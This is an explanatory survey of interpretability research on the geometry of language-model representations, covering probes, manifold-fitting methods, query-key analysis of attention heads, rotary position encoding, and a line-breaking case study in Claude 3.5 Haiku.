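### Probe weights for moral concepts and board squares

Probe weights can have a geometry without forming a curve. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trains probes for the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity), a psychological account of moral judgment. Each probe learns to separate sentences about one category from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. The models are OLMo-2 1B, OLMo-2 7B and OLMoE, which sends each token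 through only some of its parts.

The study tested whether the six weight vectors all pointed in one general "moral" direction (cosine similarities near 1) or were unrelated (near 0). The average similarity was between 0.22 and 0.27 across layers, so the vectors were typically about 75 degrees apart. For a matched set of non-moral concepts, the average was 0.013, which corresponds to almost a right angle. The moral categories therefore share something that the other concepts lack, though Reblitz-Richardson notes that it could be emotional tone rather than morality.

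The evidence for any finer structure is weaker. The six vectors spread over five dimensions after their mean was subtracted, but five is the maximum possible for six, so this only rules out a collapse into fewer dimensions. Moral foundations theory also predicts two groups, with care, fairness and liberty in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity in the other. The probes did not show this grouping, but there are only ten ways to divide six categories into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have had a p-value of 0.10.

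Because each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, many different directions could separate the sentences. Reblitz-Richardson therefore retrained each probe on 200 resampled versions of its training data to measure how much its direction changed.

The same study trained probes on dilemmas that set one category against another, such as care against authority. The probe directions for two dilemmas had an average similarity of 0.273 when the dilemmas shared a category and 0.196 when they did not. The plane spanned by the directions of a dilemma's two categories explained 2.7 times as much of the dilemma's probe direction as a mismatched plane did, but most of the probe direction lay outside both planes.

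An Othello-playing model offers a clearer case of structure among probe weights. Ordinary probes for it need 192 weight vectors, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states: empty, the current player's or the opponent's. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that builds these vectors from shared parts. It has one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state, and computes the score

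$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^T\,B(x)\,f_c,$$

where $B(x)$ is a matrix that depends linearly on the activation. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe matched the accuracy of the ordinary probes while using 57.5% as many parameters. The square vectors formed a saddle-like surface that followed the rows and columns of the board. Changing the activations along the probe's directions also changed the model's legal moves as expected. The 192 directions therefore have a common structure that a list of separate probes would miss.

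### Comparing candidate shapes

Plotting a shape that looks right leaves open whether another would fit better. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned this into a comparison of distances. *Supervised multi-dimensional scaling* (SMDS) starts with a formula for how far apart any two values should be if they lie on a given shape. With dates rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and $\delta$ as the difference between two of them, three of the formulas are:

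- for a line, $d = \delta$;
- for a circle, $d = 2\sin(\pi\min(\delta, 1-\delta))$, which puts 31 December next to 1 January;
- for separate clusters, $d = 0$ if the labels are the same and $1$ otherwise.

SMDS then finds the linear map $W$, usually into three dimensions, that best reproduces these distances, and scores it on held-out activations with the *stress*

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| - d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}.$$

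A perfect match has a stress of 0, and a map that sends every activation to the same point has a stress of 1. Repeating the procedure for each formula lets researchers rank the candidate shapes by stress.

Tiblias and colleagues compared how well seven shapes fit the representations of prompts about three people and when each of them did something. They used models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. When the prompt asked who did something first, a circle best fit the representations of the dates at the last token in nearly every model. When the prompt gave the same kind of dates but asked who was born in spring, a set of clusters fit best. The shape therefore depends on the question as well as the concept.

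Lengths of time fitted a logarithmic line best, with days, weeks, months and years about equally spaced. However, the test values were spaced logarithmically, which Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge could have produced the result.

The score $-\log S$ is higher for better fits. For a surface that combines the start date and duration of an event, it was between 2.17 and 2.60 with the true labels and about 0.5 in a control with shuffled labels. The method's flexibility alone therefore does not explain the surface.

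Ranking the shapes is harder than ruling out chance, because several often have similar scores. To break ties, Tiblias and colleagues resampled their data 500 times and tested whether the ranks differed significantly. But resampling adds no new data, and enough repetitions can make even a small difference in fit look significant, so the size of the gap between two shapes' scores is more informative than the p-value.

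There is also some evidence that models use the directions SMDS finds. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding noise along as few as two of these directions at the first layer lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the directions carry information about time that the model uses. It doesn't show what shape the dates form, because noise would do the same damage whether they lay on a circle or in clusters.

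### Learning the shape from the data

SMDS can only choose among shapes that someone has thought of. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the data determine the shape. *Superposition* here means that activations are sums of contributions from different concepts,

$$x = \phi(z) + \eta,$$

where $z$ is the value of interest, such as a release year, $\phi(z)$ traces its shape and $\eta$ contains everything else. The method looks for functions of $z$ that a linear probe can predict well, by minimising

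$$\sum_i \left(f(z_i) - w\cdot x_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda_w\|w\|^2 + \lambda_f J(f).$$

Here $J(f)$ penalises functions that bend sharply, and $f$ must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise $f = 0$ would fit perfectly. After finding one function, the method looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. For each function $f_k$, a regression on the activations then gives the direction $u_k$ along which the model encodes it. The estimated shape is $\phi(z) = u_1f_1(z) + u_2f_2(z) + \dots$

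The method therefore produces separate vectors for reading out and for encoding. Rearranging its solution shows how they are related:

$$w_k = \left(C + \tfrac{\lambda_w}{n}I\right)^{-1}u_k,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, $I$ is the identity matrix and $n$ is the number of examples. This is much like the relation that turned the circle of months into an ellipse. With a large penalty $\lambda_w$, the two vectors point in almost the same direction.

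Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and held out half of them for testing. The most predictable function was almost exactly the release year. Others bent the line into a curve, and rotating the first five functions gave features that roughly separated the decades. These predicted held-out works only moderately well, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44. For 17,381 places in the United States, many of the rotated functions each picked out a single state.

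Steering along the time curve had some success in changing the release years the model gave. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and had disappeared by layer 20. This makes it more likely that the model uses the curve, though the experiment did not compare steering along the curve with steering along a straight line.

The method makes two assumptions that real text may violate. It treats $z$ as independent of everything else in the activation, but disco songs cluster in the 1970s, so anything the model represents about disco can become part of the "time" curve. It also assumes that the contributions of different concepts add, but Sarfati and colleagues found that summing the curves for the mean and spread of a distribution failed to reproduce the activations for most combinations of the two.

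### The night sky as a test case

Stars are a good test of shape extraction because their positions on the sky are known exactly and form a sphere, whose points have no natural linear order. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for this sphere in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. Each object appeared in 25 prompts about what lies near it, such as "the closest constellation to X is", which gave 4,700 activations per layer.

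They reduced the activations at each prompt's last token with PCA and fitted a linear map from the top components to points on a unit sphere. They tested the map by predicting each object's position from a fit to all the others. With eight components, six of the seven models reached an $R^2$ of 65% to 85% at their best layers, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. Random guessing would give a median error of 90 degrees. A circle with a radius of 12 to 21 degrees covers 1% to 3% of the sky, so the probe locates an object about as precisely as naming its constellation would.

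Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not report a test with shuffled positions. With only eight components and 188 objects, however, a linear map is unlikely to produce a sphere that isn't in the representations, and shuffled positions should give an $R^2$ near zero on held-out objects. Controls vary across the other studies.

| Study | Held-out data | Shuffled labels | Rival shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues | 20% of activations, for the same nine means | None reported | None |
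| Reblitz-Richardson | New sentences | Only for groupings of probes | None, but a matched set of non-moral concepts |
| Tiblias and colleagues | New prompts | Yes | Seven candidates |
| Modell | New works and places | None reported | None, since the method learns the shape |
| Berdnikov and Liokumovich | New objects | None reported | Flat map and three-dimensional map |

The flat map is the more serious alternative to the sphere, because astronomers record positions as two numbers, right ascension and declination, which correspond to longitude and latitude. On this map, objects on either side of the zero line of right ascension are far apart, although they are neighbours in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich modelled the squared distances between activations as a weighted sum of squared distances along each coordinate of the sphere and of the map. Their fit gave right ascension a weight of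 zero or less, while the weights on the sphere's coordinates remained strong. They found no consistent relationship between an activation's distance from the centre and a star's distance from Earth.

These tests rule out the flat map but not a cylinder, which also wraps around in right ascension and differs from a sphere mainly near the poles, where the sphere closes up. Tiblias and colleagues included a cylinder in a smaller experiment on cities, and a sphere scored best in all three models they tested. Their result predates the work of Berdnikov and Liokumovich, which weakens the latter's claim that the sky is the first curved, multidimensional feature that does not reduce to simpler ones.

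Leaving out one object at a time is also a fairly easy test here. When the Orion Nebula is left out, the constellation Orion, which shares a word with it, stays in the training data. The model is also prompted to name a neighbour, so the last activation probably contains information about which names are likely to come next. If nearby objects have overlapping lists of likely neighbours, PCA can arrange them on a sphere even if the model has no dedicated representation of position, just as it arranged seven overlapping weekday directions in a circle. Leaving out a whole region of the sky, with all its stars and constellations, would be a harder test.

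The choice of prompts supports this more modest reading. Berdnikov and Liokumovich began with more varied prompts, then kept those about close neighbours in the night sky because they gave better results. With general prompts, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the top eight components contained almost no trace of the sphere.

When asked for coordinates directly, the models that can reason before answering placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within 1 degree of their true positions, far more accurately than the sphere would suggest. These models included gpt-oss-120b, the only one in which the probe found hardly any sphere. The models therefore probably don't use the sphere in these activations to recall coordinates.

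## How shapes are extracted from the query-key space of attention heads

A probe can recover a shape that the model never uses. This is less likely with queries and keys, because an attention head computes its scores from them alone. But much of the variation in queries and keys has no effect on where the head attends, and in most current models some of their geometry comes from the built-in position encoding rather than from learning.

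### What a head compares

What a head compares depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together. Suppose a head's queries hold the month in coordinates 1 and 2 and the weekday in coordinates 3 and 4, while its keys hold the month in coordinates 1 and 2 and zeros in 3 and 4. A plot of the queries would show two circles, but the head compares only months because the dot product multiplies the weekday coordinates by zero. The weekday part therefore doesn't appear in the product $W_Q^TW_K$.

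Adding the same vector $c$ to every key raises all of a query's scores by $q\cdot c$, and softmax cancels this shared shift, so the attention weights stay the same. Adding $c$ to every query does change the weights, because it raises each key's score by $c\cdot k$ and so favours some keys over others.

Differences between low scores hardly matter either, since softmax turns them all into weights near zero. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* tries to isolate what does matter in GPT-2 small. The method trains one dictionary of 2,400 directions for queries and another for keys, to reproduce the attention weights rather than the queries and keys themselves. It then trains a mask to remove every pairing of a query direction with a key direction that isn't needed to reproduce those weights. Of about 69 million combinations of a query direction, a key direction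 and a head, the mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 in each layer studied. These counts somewhat overstate how selective the mask was, because most of the directions were never active, but it still removed 80–90% of the pairings among those that were.

### The strongest directions of the product

A *singular value decomposition* (SVD) splits the product into separate comparisons, ordered by strength:

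$$W_Q^TW_K = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T, \qquad s = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i\cdot x_q)(v_i\cdot x_k).$$

The singular value decomposition splits the product of the query and key matrices into terms. Each term multiplies the query token's component along $u_i$ by the key token's component along $v_i$, then scales the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$. A change of coordinates in query-key space can turn a circle of queries into an ellipse, but it doesn't change the product or its decomposition.

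For the head that attends from each month to the month before, the product is a 30-degree rotation in the plane of the circle, so it has two equal singular values there. Each $v_i$ lies 30 degrees behind its $u_i$, so if $u_1$ points at April, $v_1$ points at March. A pair of nearly equal singular values is the sign of a possible circle, which we would miss by looking at one term at a time.

The eigenvalues of the product of a head's query and key matrices roughly indicate whether the head responds to similarity or difference. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and, separately, whether it is red. One set of heads attended from the colour back to "banana" when the colour was right, and another set did so when it was wrong. The eigenvalues skewed positive in the first set and negative in the second. Replacing "yellow" features in the queries with a "red"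 one changed the model's answer from yes to no.

An SVD of the weights can miss structure in the queries and keys because it ignores which activations occur. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied heads in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that attend to a token a fixed, small number of places back. In each model, either the queries or the keys of these heads had on average more than 90% of their squared length along a single direction. The weight matrices and the activations were each much less concentrated. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, the queries or keys line up this way because the token embeddings lie near a cone and the weights pick out its axis.

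### PCA of queries and keys

The usual first step is PCA, which takes the data into account. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes an interactive tool from Anthropic that applies PCA to every head. The tool selects the token pairs where the head's output is largest, collects their queries and keys, and plots each set on its first few principal components.

One of the heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 had already featured in a study of line breaking, where it measures the width of a line of text. The plots showed that it has three unrelated behaviours:

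- It attends from one line break to the previous one.
- It attends between the parts of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".
- It attends between the parts of a year, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776.

The three behaviours formed separate clusters in both the queries and the keys. A researcher looking for a curve of line widths in this head would have to run PCA on the line breaks alone, because differences between the clusters would otherwise dominate the plot.

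Luger and colleagues use PCA only to generate hypotheses, because the plots can mislead. A head's behaviours can look separate along directions that vary a lot but don't affect the attention score, and they can look merged when they differ in a dimension that the plot omits. Another head, which selects answers to multiple-choice questions among other things, appeared as one continuous cloud. Its key weights map features that mark content as relevant to almost the same direction, even though those features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single general behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced.

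The first component often reflects only where the query and key clusters are. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that queries and keys in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B form two tight clusters away from the origin, on roughly opposite sides of it. In Llama, a single direction accounted for over 75% of the squared distance from the origin on average. This is probably why the first component separated queries from keys in the earlier plot of fruits and animals.

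### Attribution to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues break down individual scores instead. They use a sparse autoencoder to write each activation as a sum of features, $x_q = \sum_i a_i f_i$ and $x_k = \sum_j b_j g_j$, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out gives

$$s = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,f_i^T W_Q^T W_K\, g_j + \text{terms with the constants and errors}.$$

Each term is the contribution from pairing one feature at the query token with one at the key token. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a "Mary" feature at the query token paired with a "token after Mary" feature at the key token. A feature for the names of aunts and uncles also paired with itself. The cross terms between these two pairs were weak, so each head was making at least two separate comparisons.

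In a test on a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally, suppressing the aunt-and-uncle feature in the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads made the model stop repeating "Sally" and suggest generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the feature matters. However, the attributions explain attention scores, not how those scores compare across tokens, and a token can receive more attention either because its own score is high or because the others are low.

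Attribution could also test for a circle. With one feature per month for queries and one for keys, the attributions to each pair would form a 12 × 12 table. If the head compares months on a circle, the entries would be proportional to $\cos(30^\circ(i-j-1))$ for query month $i$ and key month $j$, and the table would have rank 2. If it matches each month separately, each row would have one large entry and the table would have rank 12.

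This difference in rank may explain a difficulty that Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report in *Progress on Attention*. They tried to learn pairs of query and key features in which each feature interacts only with its partner. With one direction per feature, they couldn't reproduce a model's attention patterns accurately using a reasonable number of active features. They suspected that such features are too simple and moved on to features with several dimensions. They describe these results as preliminary. A circle needs at least two dimensions, because $\cos(\theta_q-\theta_k)=\cos\theta_q\cos\theta_k+\sin\theta_q\sin\theta_k$.

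### Contrastive covariances

Lee and colleagues, whose *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* contains the plot of fruits and animals, need no trained features. They need only examples where a chosen property of the query and key matches, and others where it doesn't. The method compares two averages:

$$\Delta C = E[q k^T \mid \text{match}] - E[q k^T \mid \text{mismatch}].$$

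If the keys in the two cases differ only in the chosen property, all other contributions cancel, and $\Delta C$ reflects only how the head uses that property. An SVD of $\Delta C$ gives matching sets of directions in query space and key space. Lee and colleagues define the property's rank as the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the squared Frobenius norm of $\Delta C$.

They first tried this where they knew the answer. They trained a single head to find one item among 16 and report its label, out of ten possible labels. Each item carried two hidden codes, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the query carried the codes of the item to find:

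$$x_i = A_1 z_{1,i} + A_2 z_{2,i} + A_y e_{y_i} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_q = B_1 z_1 + B_2 z_2 + \text{noise}.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ were random and fixed, and $e_{y_i}$ stood for the label. The codes were lists of plus and minus ones in one version and normally distributed numbers in the other. To isolate $z_1$, the researchers paired each query with two keys, one with the right $z_1$ and one with a wrong $z_1$, and gave both keys the same random $z_2$.

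The method recovered the correct ranks whenever the head had enough dimensions for both codes. When $z_1$ consisted of three signs, the recovered queries and keys each formed the eight corners of a cube, and matching corners coincided. When the codes were normally distributed, the method recovered their spherical cloud. In 51,200 test cases, swapping two items' coordinates in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swaps in random subspaces of the same size had a much smaller effect.

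When the codes needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them into overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the true ranks. When the head had plenty of dimensions, it often compared each coordinate of a code separately, so a rank of 3 may reflect three one-dimensional features rather than one three-dimensional feature. The researcher decides what counts as one property by choosing the examples.

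If the feature is the month of the year, the rank of $\Delta C$ would help distinguish a circle from twelve perpendicular directions. If matching queries and keys sit at the same twelve evenly spaced points of a unit circle, the matched average is $\tfrac{1}{2}I$ in the circle's plane and the mismatched average is $-\tfrac{1}{22}I$. Their difference is $\Delta C = \tfrac{6}{11}I$, which has rank 2. Twelve perpendicular directions would give rank 11. However, twelve points scattered over a plane would usually also give rank 2, so the researcher still has to plot the points and check their order.

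### Subspaces in language models

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wrote 2,000 prompts that each listed items from several categories and then asked for one category. They selected the three heads that attended most selectively to the items in the requested category. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), $\Delta C$ had rank 1. On 1,000 new prompts, exchanging two items' coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved much of the attention from one category to another, far more than in a random subspace of the same size. Some attention did not move, so these heads also use information outside this subspace.

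Their second experiment used prompts that put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. A model can find the box by the object's place in the list ("the second one") or by its identity ("the jam"). To isolate place, they kept the queried object fixed and shuffled the order. To isolate identity, they compared each prompt with a copy that replaced the queried object with a different one in both the list and the question. Nine heads attended to the right box at least 30% of the time.

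An item's place in the list usually had rank 2 or 3, and its identity had rank 9 or 10. Nine unrelated places would take eight dimensions, so the heads seem to arrange them in some shared, compact way. An ordered curve would explain the low rank, but Lee and colleagues report clusters and did not test for a curve. Exchanging either the place or the identity information moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. Interventions in Qwen 3 4B covered the same two tasks.

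To see how much of a score these subspaces explain, they split the query into three parts, $q = q_{\text{place}} + q_{\text{identity}} + q_{\text{rest}}$. They projected it onto the place subspace first, then projected what was left onto the identity subspace. Because scores are linear in the query, each token's score splits the same way:

$$\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{q_{\text{place}}\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + \frac{q_{\text{identity}}\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + \frac{q_{\text{rest}}\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

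In their example, identity contributed more than place, though perhaps only because its subspace is larger. The split also exposed partial mistakes that the final attention weights could hide, such as a place component that favoured the wrong box. The split left part of each score unexplained, and if the two subspaces overlap, whichever comes first gets credit for the shared part.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

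Heads can reverse the geometry of the residual stream. One head in *HeadVis* attends mainly between places and people, in ways that made little sense at first. In one text it attended from the Knicks, a basketball team, to the player Jason Kidd, but not from the Nets, the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues guessed that it attends to whatever doesn't belong.

The head was tested on 185 generated sentences that each described five cities as being in one country, when one of the five was foreign. In 98% of them, it attended from the country more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the others. By chance this would happen 20% of the time.

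They then computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city in separate short sentences, and subtracted the average query and the average key. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights turn a positive similarity into a negative one. The exact value of −0.47 depends partly on the head's arbitrary coordinates, but its sign doesn't, because changing those coordinates leaves the dot product unchanged.

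The test sentences isolate only part of what the head does. In ordinary text, many of its strongest examples had no obvious odd one out, and some didn't involve places. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia onto that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, while replacing it with each of the other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27. Most plots label keys by their tokens, which would not have shown that the "a" carried information about Zambia.

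A single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. Jermyn and colleagues found that limiting each learned attention feature to one head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same error. Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case in a real language model of a behaviour that can be understood only by looking at several heads together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has since split a model's weights into components that can span several heads, and reports that the attention components usually do, for example in attention to the previous token. If a shape is spread across heads in this way, plots of individual heads might show only fragments of it.

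### The torus built into rotary position encoding

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) divides the $d$ coordinates of each query and key into $d/2$ pairs and rotates each pair at its own rate. At position $p$, pair $\ell$ turns by the angle $p\,\theta_\ell$, with

$$\theta_\ell = \beta^{-2(\ell-1)/d}.$$

The original version of RoPE used a base $\beta$ of 10,000, according to *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026). *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) notes that the first pair of dimensions rotates by 1 radian per token, so it completes a turn about every 6.3 tokens. With this base, the last pair in a 128-dimensional head takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a turn.

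Now move one fixed key through the text. Suppose that its coordinates in pair $\ell$ have length $r_\ell$ and angle $\varphi_\ell$ before rotation. At position $p$ they become

$$\left(r_\ell\cos(\varphi_\ell + p\,\theta_\ell),\ r_\ell\sin(\varphi_\ell + p\,\theta_\ell)\right).$$

The length $r_\ell$ of each coordinate pair doesn't depend on the position $p$, so each pair stays on a circle, and the whole key stays on a product of 64 circles, a 64-dimensional torus. As only $p$ varies, the key traces a curve on this torus. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) describes this motion as a bank of oscillators whose phases advance steadily with position. Every model that uses RoPE has such curves, even if its weights are random.

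The curve never returns to its starting point, because the first pair has turned by $p$ radians after $p$ tokens and, since $\pi$ is irrational, no whole number of radians is a whole number of turns. Kronecker's theorem, which *Sliding Window Persistence of Quasiperiodic Functions* (2021) uses to analyse such curves, implies that the positions in an endless text would come arbitrarily close to every point of a torus. Linear relations between the rates reduce the dimension of that torus. With $\beta = 10{,}000$ and $d = 128$, each pair turns exactly ten times as fast as the pair 16 places later, so the last 16 angles determine all the others and an endless text would fill only a 16-dimensional torus. Real texts cover much less, since over 4,096 tokens 18 of the 64 pairs don't complete a turn and the slowest moves only 27 degrees.

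A plot of a few coordinates can look like a learned torus. For example, coordinate pairs 1 and 5 turn by 1 and 0.56 radians per token, and 4,096 positions cover the product of their two circles quite densely. Persistent homology would probably give the Betti numbers of a torus, even though all the points come from one key.

Some real heads come close to having a fixed key. In the heads that Cheng and colleagues studied, the queries or keys are nearly the same for every token before rotation. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then approximately

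$$s_{ij} = \sum_\ell A_\ell\cos\left(\theta_\ell(i-j) + \phi_\ell\right),$$

where the $A_\ell$ and $\phi_\ell$ hardly depend on the tokens. The head attends to whichever distance makes the cosines peak together. In prompts of 6,000 random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their usual attention at that distance, so their behaviour has little to do with meaning.

### Separating learned shapes from the built-in curve

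The simplest remedy is to analyse queries and keys before the rotation. If a head stores the months on a circle in its fastest pair, moving one token later rotates March from 90 to 147 degrees, almost to May's original position. Combining months from many positions after the rotation would therefore scramble their order.

Rotation also makes PCA less effective, for the same reason. *KV-COBRA* (2026), a study of how to compress stored keys, notes that their covariance is the same at every position before rotation but changes with position afterwards. Averaging the covariance $\Sigma$ of a single pair of coordinates over full turns gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,I$, so any elongated cloud becomes round. In *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026), low-rank approximations of the keys in Mistral 7B and LLaMA-2 13B had 41–64% more error after rotation than before.

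Wertheimer and colleagues measured the spread with the *stable rank*, the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by their squared length along the strongest direction. It is 1 for a single repeated key and 2 for points spread evenly around a circle. They prove that, in a long enough text, rotation raises the stable rank of a fixed key by a factor of at least 2, and by as much as $d$ if the key is spread evenly over all the pairs. A high dimension after rotation is therefore not evidence of rich content.

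Working before the rotation has a cost, because the head scores tokens after it. At distance $\Delta$, the relevant product is $W_Q^T R(\Delta) W_K$, where $R(\Delta)$ contains all the rotations, and $W_Q^TW_K$ describes only distance zero. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits it into two parts:

$$W_Q^T R(\Delta) W_K = W_Q^TW_K + W_Q^T\left(R(\Delta) - I\right)W_K.$$

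The first part depends only on content, and the second also depends on distance. The squared size of the second part relative to the first, averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, measures how much position can matter to a head. Across four models, this ratio was lowest in heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to what followed it, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. For heads with a low ratio, an analysis of queries and keys before rotation should be close to what the head computes. For other heads, researchers have to check a shape at the distances where the head attends.

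Another way to separate the shape formed by the months from the effect of RoPE's rotation is to put every month at the same position in otherwise identical sentences. The rotation then turns all the keys by the same angles, which preserves the distances between them, so any differences in shape come from the months. For comparison, moving one month through many positions shows the curve that the rotation produces by itself. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* also covers variants that leave some coordinates unrotated, and a circle in those coordinates can't come from the rotation.

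*RACE* (2026) proves that selecting coordinates gives the same result before and after rotation only if whole pairs are kept or removed, so researchers who want to drop dimensions before comparing the two should drop them in whole pairs. Bento shows that if attention scores must stay the same at every distance, a head's coordinates can be changed only by rotating each pair and scaling it uniformly. A circle within one pair therefore stays round, but a circle that spans two pairs can become an ellipse because the pairs can be scaled by different amounts.

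Keys can encode position even before RoPE rotates them, because the activations they are computed from may already contain it. GPT-2 learned a helix for position without RoPE, and a model with RoPE could in principle learn a similar shape that carries over to its keys. If a curve of positions appears before the rotation in a trained model but not in one with random weights, training produced it.

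## A case study of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Archived emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width, with a newline wherever the next word would not fit. Language models learn to predict these newlines, although their input doesn't state how many characters each token has. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They found curves in the residual stream, then examined how the query and key matrices of individual attention heads transform those curves.

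### The task and the data

To decide whether to start a new line, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. In the study's main example, the text is wrapped at 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. The natural next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight are left. The model predicts a newline with a probability of 0.79.

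For the larger experiments, the researchers removed all newlines from a collection of prose, then inserted new ones at the last word boundary that kept each line within $k$ characters, for $k = 15, 20, \dots, 150$. The model adapted to every width, and by the third line it gave newlines a high probability in the right places.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to work out the mechanism with probes and patching alone but made little progress. Some of their probes targeted quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position in the line and line width. They also hadn't expected the model to represent the width only at newline tokens.

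They found a better starting point in sparse features, which they took from a dictionary of 10 million features. The dictionary was trained much like a sparse autoencoder, but on several layers at once. They then drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influence which others on a single prompt. The graph contained separate features for the position in the current line, the width of the previous line and the distance to the limit.

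### A curve for the character count

The *character count* at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own. A linear probe after layer 1 predicts it with an $R^2$ of 0.985. The model could store the count along either a straight line or a helix and pass this test, because one of a helix's coordinates is linear.

To see the shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages lie along a curve with intrinsic dimension 1 that bends through these six dimensions. It resembles a helix in the first three components and forms a more complicated twist in the next three.

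Ten features in the dictionary cover this curve. Each is active over a limited range of counts, for example about 35 to 55 for one feature and about 45 to 65 for another. At most counts two features are active, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. When they rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, the averages followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

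The kinks help test whether the count is continuous. If the model had only ten states and mixed neighbouring ones, the averages would lie on straight segments between ten corners. The actual averages are smoother, but averaging can hide irregularities.

The researchers also trained a classifier with one weight vector for each of the 150 counts. After layer 1, its typical error was about five characters. Six components explained 82% of the variance among the weight vectors, compared with 95% for the average activations. These figures can differ because the classifier's weights also depend on how the activations scatter around their averages.

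The weight vectors for neighbouring counts are similar. As the counts get further apart, the similarity drops below zero and then becomes positive again. This pattern, called *ringing*, occurs when a curve with many distinguishable points has to fit into few dimensions. The average activations and the feature directions show the same pattern, so it is not an artefact of training the probes.

### How attention heads build the curve

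No token contains the character count, so the model has to add up token lengths. The input embeddings contain some information about these lengths. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of tokens with the same number of characters, the averages for lengths 1 to 14 formed a rough circle in the first two principal components and oscillated in the third. These three components captured 70% of the variance.

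Heads in layer 0, the model's first layer, turn these lengths into a first estimate of the count. Each one attends only to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. One of the heads works roughly as follows:

1. For about the first four tokens, it attends to the newline, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20. A line with only three tokens so far seldom has more characters than that.
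2. Over the next few tokens, its attention moves away from the newline, and its output shifts towards higher counts.
3. Once it no longer attends to the newline, its output favours a count of about 40, the length of eight tokens with five characters each.
4. If the tokens it attends to are short, its output shifts towards counts of 10 to 35. If they are long, it shifts towards counts above 40.

Other heads shift their attention away from the newline earlier or later in the line. Each layer-0 head's output lies close to a single ray, but the sum of the outputs follows a curve because the heads change at different points in the line. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Eleven heads from the first two layers raise this to 0.97, because the layer-1 heads can start from layer 0's estimate.

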